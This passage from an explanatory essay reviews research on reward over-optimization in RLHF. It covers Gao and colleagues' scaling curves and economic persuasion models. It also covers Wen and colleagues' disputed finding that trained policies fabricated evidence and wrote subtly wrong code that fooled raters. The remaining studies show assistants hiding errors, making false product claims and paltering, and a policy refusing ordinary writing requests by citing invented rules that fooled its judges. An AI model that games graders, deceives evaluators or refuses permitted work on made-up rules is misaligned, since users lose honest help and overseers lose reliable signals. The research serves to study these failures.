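They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the best, which leaves the policy's parameters alone. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

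best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the losses that accumulate later. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak comes at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for instance, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 at *d* = 2 and returns to its starting value at *d* = 4. In reinforcement learning the decline is slower, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The proxy score keeps rising in the meantime, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress.

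Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted well when they selected from up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further against them before its gold score fell. More training data generally helped too. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes. They also tried a KL penalty, a common precaution that penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. In their setup, it worked like stopping training early and gave no better gold score for the same distance moved.

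Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn in the curves to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. A proxy may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer it saw, and a policy trained against it will eventually write answers that are too long. Random error in the proxy can't explain the downturn. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, an output that scores two points above average is on average one point better. Optimization then improves true quality by half as much as the proxy score, but with well-behaved noise it never makes quality worse.

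These curves provide little evidence about convincing errors, though they are often cited as evidence that RLHF goes wrong. The gold model stands in for human approval, which may differ from truth. A policy that learned to write convincing errors would still be on the rising part of the curve, because the gold model would also score its answers highly. The curve falls when outputs score well with the proxy but poorly with the gold model, which is a failure to transfer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what they want, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

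A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found a similar decline in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold model. Correcting for length, the best-known bias, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. So developers can't avoid over-optimization just by dropping the explicit grader or correcting for length.

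Gao and colleagues estimated that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh feedback would raise the gold score, but they did not test this. They also warned against extrapolating their curves to policies that can deliberately manipulate a grader, which theirs could not. Exposure identifies the flaw a policy is likely to exploit, whereas the curves only describe the total damage.

### A score and a reply

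Barbara learned from Andy's reply about Steve's mother which step of her argument had failed. From a score of zero, she would have learned only that he wasn't convinced, and the policy receives only the score. Some of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but the training program used only the final verdict.

The reward also doesn't show which part of an answer earned it. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so an invented quotation gets as much credit as the correct calculation beside it. Only comparing many answers, some with the quotation and some without, can separate their effects on the reward.

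Training makes that comparison possible by producing many answers. A run of 300 rounds with 256 answers each produces 76,800 answers, or about 34 for each of the 2,229 questions in the training set of hard problems. No human listener would sit through 34 attempts at the same point. By the third, Andy would be annoyed with Barbara and would probably start to doubt whatever else she said about Steve.

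A fixed grader can't react to repetition, because it judges each answer without any record of the others. When a worthless pattern took over a run, most of the eight answers to a problem could be the same string, and the grader marked them one at a time. Anyone who received eight brackets in a row would notice. A failed attempt makes the policy a little less likely to repeat it, but it doesn't make the grader any stricter with the next attempt.

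A grader that returns only a score has one advantage over an audience that raises objections, since objections also teach a speaker how to defend a false conclusion. Each score reveals less about the grader's weaknesses than an objection would, so the policy has to find them by trial and error. This is a weak defence against a policy that gets tens of thousands of trials.

### The case for a fixed rule

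Economists who study persuasion have reached a result that seems to contradict all this. They consider a listener who announces in advance how he will respond to every possible piece of evidence and can't change his mind, so he is committed much as a fixed grader is. If he chooses his rule well, he does at least as well as a listener who decides after hearing the evidence, because he could always commit to doing what he would have done anyway.

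Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, give an example with five facts, each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to agree only if at least three support her. The speaker knows all five but has time to present only two, so she will pick two that help her.

A listener who accepts any two supporting facts is wrong in 10 of the 32 possible cases, those in which exactly two facts support the speaker. He makes fewer errors if he divides the five facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepts only a pair from the same group. If three or more facts support the speaker, at least two of them must be in the same group, so a speaker who deserves to succeed always can. An undeserving speaker succeeds only if her two supporting facts share a group, which happens in four of the 32 cases, and no rule produces fewer errors.

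The speaker knows the fixed rule and exploits it as best she can. The rule still works because its designer expected her to select her evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that, when there are finitely many possible situations and the listener can only accept or reject, he would still be willing to follow the best rule after hearing the speaker. A listener who hasn't committed to a rule in advance can therefore do as well as the best fixed rule, but no better.

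Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, prove a related result for listeners who choose an amount instead of accepting or rejecting. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what he is worth, and the professor wants to be paid as much as possible. The professor can hide evidence of his value but can't invent it. Half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad news and are worth 30.

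Professors with good news present it and receive 90. Those with bad news keep quiet, and the dean, who can't tell them from colleagues with no news, pays everyone who is silent the group's average value of 50. He could not do better by publishing a salary scale in advance. To persuade professors to reveal bad news, he would have to pay them more for it than for silence, although they are worth less. That would take salaries further from what people are worth, so the best scale he can publish is 90 for good news and 50 for everybody else, which is what he would have paid without one.

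If this carried over to training, the contrast between a score and a reply would matter much less. The theory already assumes that the speaker knows the listener's rule, so she would gain nothing from thousands of attempts to discover it. A listener with the best possible rule would also gain nothing from remembering past deceptions, because his rule already accounts for deception.

### Assumptions that a learned grader breaks

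These models assume that the speaker wants the highest reward whatever the truth is, and that the speaker knows the rule. Both assumptions fit training well, because the GRPO formula contains no term for correctness and a policy comes to behave as if it knew the rule.

The assumption that speakers can't fabricate evidence fits this setting badly. Suppose the dean has published his salary scale and professors learn to forge acceptance letters. Everyone presents a letter and receives 90, although the average professor is worth 60. A dean who could change his mind would notice he was overpaying and cut the salary to 60. The best fixed scale would also pay everyone 60, so being able to change his mind would only let him correct the mistake in his published scale. To tell good professors from bad ones again, he would have to check the letters with the journals.

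The reward model in Wen and colleagues' story experiment never saw the story, so it couldn't check any claims against it. A grader that could check even a small part of the story could do much better, if the policy couldn't predict which part it would check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) analyzes a case in which the merit of a speaker's request depends on two aspects of a situation and the listener can check only one. The listener often does best to hear the speaker's claims first and then choose at random which to check, because the speaker then risks being caught in a false claim about either aspect.

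Hart and colleagues also assume that truth has a slight advantage, so a speaker who would receive the same reward either way tells the whole truth. They need this assumption to exclude odd outcomes, such as one in which professors never present evidence because the dean ignores it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) reaches the same outcome without the assumption, by excluding arrangements that a group of speaker types would gain by abandoning together.

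People seem to favour the truth more strongly than the theory requires. Osun and Ozbay's experiment *Evidence Games*, which shares its main title with Hart and colleagues' article, found that commitment did make a difference. Evaluators who could commit to a reward scheme judged people more accurately, and the people they judged earned more. The researchers suggest that some participants disliked lying enough to reveal bad evidence at their own expense, and that a scheme fixed in advance could take advantage of this. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) likewise suggests that asking people for a concrete fact makes better use of their reluctance to lie than asking them to choose an abstract message.

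GRPO does not itself make a policy reluctant to answer dishonestly. If an honest answer and a dishonest one to the same problem receive the same score, they have the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the honest one. Earlier training may have left the policy with a tendency to be honest, but GRPO will weaken that tendency if exploiting a flaw in the grader scores higher than answering honestly.

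The truth assumption causes a further difficulty when a grader can only pass or fail an answer. Jiang (2020), in *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, describes a regulator who must approve or reject an aircraft design and needs to be at least two-thirds sure that it is good. Half of all designs are good, and the manufacturer of a bad one has evidence of the fault two times in three but can conceal it. If manufacturers always conceal such evidence, silence leaves the regulator only 50% sure, and it rejects the design. A manufacturer that faces rejection anyway loses nothing by disclosing the evidence, so under the truth assumption it does. But if all manufacturers with evidence disclose it, silence makes the regulator 75% sure and it approves, which gives them a reason to conceal again. No stable outcome satisfies the assumption, so Hart and colleagues' theorem doesn't extend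 directly to pass-or-fail graders. Glazer and Rubinstein's result does cover them, but it shows only that a good outcome is possible, and others may be too.

The most serious difference is where the rule comes from. The dean knows how many professors have good news, bad news or none, and he works out the best response to what each will do. A reward model instead learns its scores from people's opinions of earlier outputs, whose writers had not yet adapted to it. Training then changes the policy, so even a rule that suited the old outputs can fail on the new ones, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The economists' theorems concern the best fixed rule, whereas a grader that accepts any two supporting facts will keep making 10 errors in 32 throughout training.

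A fixed grader that has been prepared for a policy's tricks can resist them, as xVerify did in all six of its runs. But xVerify faced 14 strings that researchers already knew about, and it was given the correct answer. A grader of essays or advice has no correct answer to compare against, and nobody can list every quotation a policy might invent.

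## The disputed evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead people

A policy that can exploit a fixed grader can't necessarily fool people. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wen and colleagues tested whether such policies do fool people. They trained policies against automated graders and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted was 18 to 24 percentage points higher after training. But critics who examined the code argue that the training gave the policies little to learn except persuasion.

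### Stories and programs

Wen and colleagues looked for what they call unintended sophistry, in which training makes a policy's wrong outputs more convincing although nobody intended it to mislead. They expected this because a grader modelled on human ratings may share the raters' weaknesses.

For the story questions, they kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. They started with Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. They then trained it separately with two reward models. One was specific to the task and was trained on human verdicts on arguments about such stories. The other was the general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

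The third setting used programming problems from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. The policy was a fine-tuned version of Deepseek-Coder-7B. There were too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how people checked them. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its problem's two simplest benchmark tests. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.63 with each other, and only 0.49 with true correctness.

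The programming grader was therefore designed to resemble the people who would later judge the outputs. This made transfer more likely than with a grader chosen for some other reason, but developers do the same when they fit a reward model to human ratings.

In all three settings, the researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm than GRPO.

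### What people approved

The researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge the story answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed careless raters, including people who simply agreed with the model. The story raters had the passage and three minutes per answer. The programming raters had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests.

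Raters gave their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. The incentive was stronger for programming than for the story questions described earlier, with a fully confident verdict earning $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Each rater saw a question only once.

| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programming |
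|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The raters did not just become more generous. If they had, they would have approved more of the correct outputs too. The table allows a rough check of this, because

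approval − error rate = *c*(2*t* − 1)

where *c* is the share of outputs that are correct and *t* is the share of correct outputs that raters approve. If *c* stays the same, any change in the left side comes from *t*. With the general reward model the left side rose by only 2.0 points, and in programming it fell by 0.1, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model it fell by 9.6 points. About half of those answers were correct, which means that raters approved roughly 10 points fewer of the correct ones while approving many more of the wrong ones.

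Wen and colleagues' raters became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When Cai and colleagues gave model judges a plain justification, the judges accepted more of both but remained about as good at telling them apart.

Chance is unlikely to explain the increases in false positive rates. In each setting, the rates come from about 100 questions that both versions of the policy answered incorrectly. If the verdicts are independent, the difference between two such rates has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. All three increases are larger than that, but their exact size is uncertain. The error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain, with only ten raters and a p-value of 0.049.

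The raters also tried at least as hard when they judged the trained policy's outputs. The story raters used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety among them.

### How wrong outputs became convincing

Both versions of the story policy invented evidence, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. It also contradicted itself. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended up defending B, and the rater noticed. The trained policy argued consistently for a single answer, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

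One question asked what might happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The trained policy wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with figures on how much open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated, and one rater cited them as a reason to agree. But even genuine figures for national economies would not have shown that publishers gain. A careful reader could have rejected the argument without opening the passage, so lack of access to the facts does not fully explain why the rater agreed.

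The trained programming policy wrote wrong programs that passed the raters' own tests, which it had never seen. In one case, its program passed every test that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test, and its clearly named parts let the rater find the mistake. The trained policy's wrong programs generally had fewer such parts and more complicated control flow. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on testing it.

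The trained policy also avoided mistakes that raters habitually look for. In one problem, a cinema clerk who starts with no money sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of customers holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can give everyone change. The untrained model's program referred to the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the rater spotted this. The trained policy's program had no such obvious mistake and passed five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

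These programs show that training can lead a model to produce mistakes that a competent person misses, even when the model gives no reasons for its answer. The story arguments are closer to the original worry about justifications.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF policy. This may be because a model trained to respond to a trigger must represent that trigger internally, whereas the RLHF policy may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

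### Rewarding correctness instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the policies on true correctness. A story answer earned a reward only if it was the right choice, and a program only if it passed all the tests. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards.

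Whether reinforcement learning makes wrong outputs much more convincing therefore depends on what it rewards. The control is less informative about what a better grader of arguments would do, because the reward on story questions depended only on the chosen answer. Training did nothing to improve the arguments, and raters often found them so unconvincing that they chose "unsure", which counted as disapproval. This would keep the false positive rate low even if the policy were no more honest.

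In programming, where there was no separate argument, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better. This is stronger evidence that a more accurate grader would have prevented some of the harm.

### Missing and shortened stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll posted their re-examination in December 2025, and a version appeared in the ICLR blog track in 2026. They had intended to build on the study and began by running its code with the general reward model. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

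They found a likely reason in the way the code prepared the stories. It cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. To find out what the policy could still have known, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one was enough to determine the answer. It was not enough for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. (GPT-4o's judgement is only a model's estimate, but with the full stories it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly.)

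The reward model received none of the story, so in most cases the policy could only guess an answer and earn its reward by making the argument for it sound good.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper mentions neither problem. This is not quite fair, because an appendix table in the paper lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could reasonably assume that Wen and colleagues left it out to save space.

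The code for the programming task also truncated both the problem description and the policy's program at 384 tokens, and roughly 30–35% of the descriptions were longer than that. A length limit can favor dense code, which could explain why the policy's programs became harder to read. The policy might also have written complicated programs to cover requirements that were cut from the descriptions.

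These limits explain the programming results less well than the story results. Most problem descriptions were complete, and the grader ran the programs instead of judging how they looked. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect on the programming task. The rise in the false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore harder to dismiss, despite the small number of raters.

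### The original authors' reply

The original authors told Chandna and colleagues that they deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to simulate real raters, who have too little time to check every answer against a long article. The first author also pointed to earlier work in which human judges could not see the whole story. The authors replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies, unlike frontier laboratories, can't afford to train on long texts.

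They also defend the word "unintended", because they never prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception. The critics think that a training process with so little information nudges a policy towards deception whatever its designers intend. The disagreement on this point is mainly about how to use the word.

The defence of the reward model is only partly convincing. Even in three minutes, a rater can search the story for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. According to the critics, the judges in the earlier work also had help that the reward model lacked, such as a tool that verified quotations. And the raters' lack of time does not explain why the policy received less than a tenth of the story it had to answer questions about.

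The reply also weakens the study's claim to have tested standard practice. Deliberately withholding the facts from a grader can still help researchers study what happens when graders are ignorant. But the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF leads to convincing errors, because that depends on how many developers train with graders and policies that have so little information.

### The rerun with full stories

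Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also changed the prompts so the policy wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, instead of defending a choice it had already made.

The policy's accuracy rose with its reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%. Giving correct answers becomes a practical way to earn reward when the policy can find them and its grader can recognize them.

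The rerun covered only one of the three original settings. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the researchers had a limited academic budget. They did not try the task-specific reward model, although they expect it would have had the same problems. For programming, they examined only the data and the starting model.

They also did not ask people to judge the outputs. They argue that a policy must first learn to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people by the same means. This follows the original paper's reasoning, but accuracy can't show whether the policy misleads people. The false positive rate is calculated only from wrong answers, and 28% of the retrained policy's answers were still wrong. Nobody knows whether people would find those answers more convincing than the wrong answers from before training.

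Suppose the false positive rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did originally. Wrong answers that people approve would then fall from about 24% of all outputs (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702). The policy would produce fewer convincing errors, but each remaining error would be harder to catch. A developer might well accept that, but the result would still confirm part of what Wen and colleagues claimed.

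### Restoring the missing information problem

The rerun changed several things at once, so Chandna and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the story text. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they did not find reward hacking, which they defined as reward rising while accuracy falls.

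Chandna and colleagues state that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment. If so, reward hacking should have returned when they removed the text again, but it did not. The missing text may still have been necessary, with Llama 2 or the original prompts also contributing. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, but they argue that the original result is fragile either way, because it disappears with a different model or a modest change of prompt.

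Their definition of reward hacking may also have been too narrow. It requires accuracy to fall, but accuracy has little room to fall when a policy starts close to chance on two-answer questions. Wen and colleagues' main finding was that correctness barely changed while wrong answers became more convincing. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat could also be producing more convincing wrong answers, but this definition would not count that as reward hacking.

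Another difference is that the new prompts told the policy that a fact-checking program would mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If this check remained in place when the researchers removed the stories, the reward model could still penalize invented quotations, so the missing text would have done less harm than in the original experiment. Running the test with and without the check would show whether this happened.

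No published study appears to have repeated the human ratings with the corrected training. Such a study would need to train policies with the short and the full stories, keep the model and prompts the same, and show people wrong answers from before and after each training run.

### What evaluators without the facts reward

The dispute is partly about whether to blame RLHF or the evaluator's ignorance. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, a person compares two sequences of actions by an AI system but sees only part of what happened. She forms a belief about the rest and prefers the sequence that seems better on average under that belief. Because RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything, it ends up rewarding the system for how good an outcome looks to her.

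They measure how far she overrates an outcome as

overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

and define an underestimation error in the same way with the two values exchanged. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the user sees no message, she can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −5 to her and an untouched computer 0, and that when she sees no message she thinks there is a 90% chance that nothing happened. A hidden failure then has an apparent value of −0.5, while a visible failure has an apparent value of −5. Hiding the message gains the assistant 4.5 points without helping the user.

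Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation as increasing an evaluator's overestimation of how well a policy performs. They define overjustification as sacrificing some real value to correct an unfairly low impression, for example by filling a log with detail to prove that the work was done. They prove that if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, a policy that is optimal under her feedback but not in reality must show one or both of these behaviors.

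The proof assumes that the evaluator is otherwise quite rational, so a lack of information is enough to cause the problem. It also suggests that she could give better feedback by learning how the policy behaves, not only by seeing more. If she knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, she would know how often silence hides a failure, and her feedback would lead to the right policy even if she saw nothing. No real evaluator knows this much, but someone who has caught a policy hiding errors knows more about what its silence means than a fixed grader does.

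In the story experiment, both the grader and the policy lacked information, and the rerun supplied it to both. Neither experiment shows what happens when the policy knows the facts and its evaluator doesn't. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, while the customer could see only the price and had to ask about the rest.

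They looked at what the assistant claimed about the feature a customer wanted. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was about seven times as likely to say yes when the product had the feature as when it lacked it. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the customer could learn very little from its answer. False claims increased somewhat more when the assistant had no information, as the critics of the story experiment would expect. But most of the increase also occurred when the assistant had been told that the feature was missing, so a policy can learn to mislead an uninformed evaluator even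 when it has the information itself.

No people supplied feedback for this training. The assistants came from the earlier experiments by Liang and colleagues, where a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. The result is therefore evidence about RLHF's optimization method when used with a simulated evaluator that can't see the facts. It also fits the better results from delayed ratings, where the same kind of evaluator knew more about the outcome.

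Together, these experiments support the claim that optimizing for approval is dangerous when the evaluator can't see what makes an answer right, even if the approval doesn't come from humans. That claim is narrower than the title of Wen and colleagues' paper suggests. The programming result suggests that partial access may not be enough, because a grader that runs two simple tests gets some real information about a program but misses most of its faults.

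### Other measures of truthfulness after RLHF

False claims are easy to count when a product either has a feature or lacks it. Liang and colleagues also wanted to measure whether a model cares about the truth, in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about each product and treated the probability it gave to the statement being true as its belief, *p*. They then compared this with what it claimed to the customer, *y*, which is 1 if it said the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false:

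Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs. It is also near 0 if the model consistently says the opposite of what it believes, since a liar has to pay attention to the truth. It is near 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting what it believed, not more confused about the products.

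The index can't show why this happened. A model that has learned to say yes to every customer will score high, whether or not it has learned anything about deceiving people. The reason makes little difference to the customer, but it matters for predicting what the model would do when saying yes does not earn approval.

Liang and colleagues also used a language model, o3-mini, to label four kinds of misleading language. In the shopping conversations, RLHF increased all four:

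- paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, by 57.8%;
- unverified claims by 55.6%;
- empty rhetoric by 39.8%;
- vague qualifiers, or "weasel words", by 26.8%.

Paltering became the most harmful of these. An answer that contained it reduced the value of the customer's choice by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. This makes the problem harder to solve by checking facts, because an assistant can praise a fund's past returns and omit its high risk without making a false statement.

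The effects carried over to other subjects, but they were much smaller than in the conversations where training had rewarded such language. On 2,400 scenarios in which assistants played roles such as financial adviser or car salesperson, the four kinds of language increased by about 8% to 10%, and on political questions by 4% to 10%. Liang and colleagues had also found that assistants trained only on shopping conversations with immediate feedback did worse on general tests of truthfulness and hallucination.

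*Machine Bullshit* used people mainly to check the labels, in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. The participants agreed with each other very poorly, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model agreed with the majority of participants in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of them gave the same label. The labels are therefore reasonable in clear cases, but people often disagree about what counts as empty rhetoric. The false claims about product features are firmer evidence. Neither measure shows how many people would have believed the assistant, although in the earlier study with 200 shoppers, people did make bad purchases on the advice of such assistants.

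*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a more general explanation of when preference training makes a model less truthful. Its theorems show that agreement with a user's false premise increases when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers accept a false premise. If 35% of its highest-scoring answers do, optimizing for the score will make the model accept the premise more often, and if only 10% do, less often. This condition is close to the careful version of premise 3, because it depends on how the grader ranks answers the model already writes.

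RLHF should therefore not increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are deliberately wrong or useless. It compared public versions of models from two families, some fine-tuned only on examples and others also trained on preferences. Those trained only on examples faked slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a large effect. This faking also differs from the errors in the story experiment because its purpose is to avoid helping with something harmful, and ordinary preference data may do little to reward it.

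## What models learn when a language-model judge supplies the reward

Wen and colleagues' reward models scored answers without written reasoning. A language-model judge that reasons in writing before scoring can compare an answer with the user's request, so it might be harder to deceive. Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

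### Training on copies of a stronger judge

Liu and colleagues based their design on Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold model. Their reference judge, the strong open model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores on about 164,000 examples.

Some of these judges learned to give only a score. Others learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well, and then went through a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for coming close to its score:

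reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference judge's score)² / 81

A judge that misses by three points earns about 0.89. In practice, this round mainly taught the judges to finish their verdicts properly.

The researchers then used GRPO to train three small policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on the scores of one judge at a time. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 instructions held out from training.

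Nearly all the policies ended up scoring close to the maximum from the judge that trained them. When the training judge gave only a score, however, the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers suspected that the policies had found an effective strategy after long exploration, and identified it by reading the answers.

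### Refusals based on invented rules

One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge refused, saying that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then marked its response as finished, praised itself for refusing correctly, and quoted a made-up policy that banned essays, personal development plans and advice about habits. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of the model's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

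This justification is literally false because the model cites a rule that it invented to fit the request. If the rule were real, the refusal would be correct.

Unlike the reward model in the story experiment, the reference judge could have checked the claim against the user's request and its own grading instructions, neither of which contained a ban on essays. In its written reasoning, it first wrongly stated that the policy disallowed a 350-word essay, although its only source for this was the answer it was grading. From that premise, it reasonably concluded that refusing was right, and it gave the answer 9 out of 9.

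The grading instructions already required the judge to mark down answers designed to win a high score. The researchers added warnings about this particular strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

They also tried the policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On creative-writing prompts, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This put an eight-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. (The two Qwen policies did not do as well, which the researchers put down to differences between the original models.)

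A stronger judge doesn't help if it makes the same mistake as the weaker one. The training judges had copied the reference judge's reasoning, so an argument that satisfied them was likely to satisfy it as well. That can't explain why GPT-4.1 made the mistake too, since nobody had trained a judge to imitate it. Language-model judges seem to have a more general tendency to accept a rule because the answer quotes it, and greater ability doesn't prevent this if the judge doesn't check where the rule came from.

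### Why agreement with the reference judge was misleading

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' reference scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
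| 14B, score only, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without copying the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

How closely a judge agreed with the reference judge did not predict the reference scores that resulted from using it. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but it led to much lower reference scores. Two of the reasoning judges had almost the same agreement but opposite results, and only one of them had copied the reference judge's reasoning.

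The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained more 8B judges on shorter versions of the reference judge's reasoning. Policies trained with a judge that wrote 43 tokens on average quickly reached high training rewards, but their reference scores suffered badly. Policies trained with a judge that wrote 200 tokens did better, though on average not as well as those trained with a judge that wrote about 980.

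Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge is effective only if it has learned from the reference judge's reasoning and reasons at sufficient length. But the Llama policy earned its high reference score by learning to invent rules. These comparisons may therefore show that the more closely a training judge's reasoning resembles the reference judge's, the more likely both are to accept the same bad argument. The judges without reasoning did less harm in that respect, because the developer can at least see from a falling reference score that something is wrong.

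The 738 test answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, which contained other models' answers to ordinary instructions. Like Lyu and colleagues' accuracy test, they probably included few or no examples of the exploit that later emerged.

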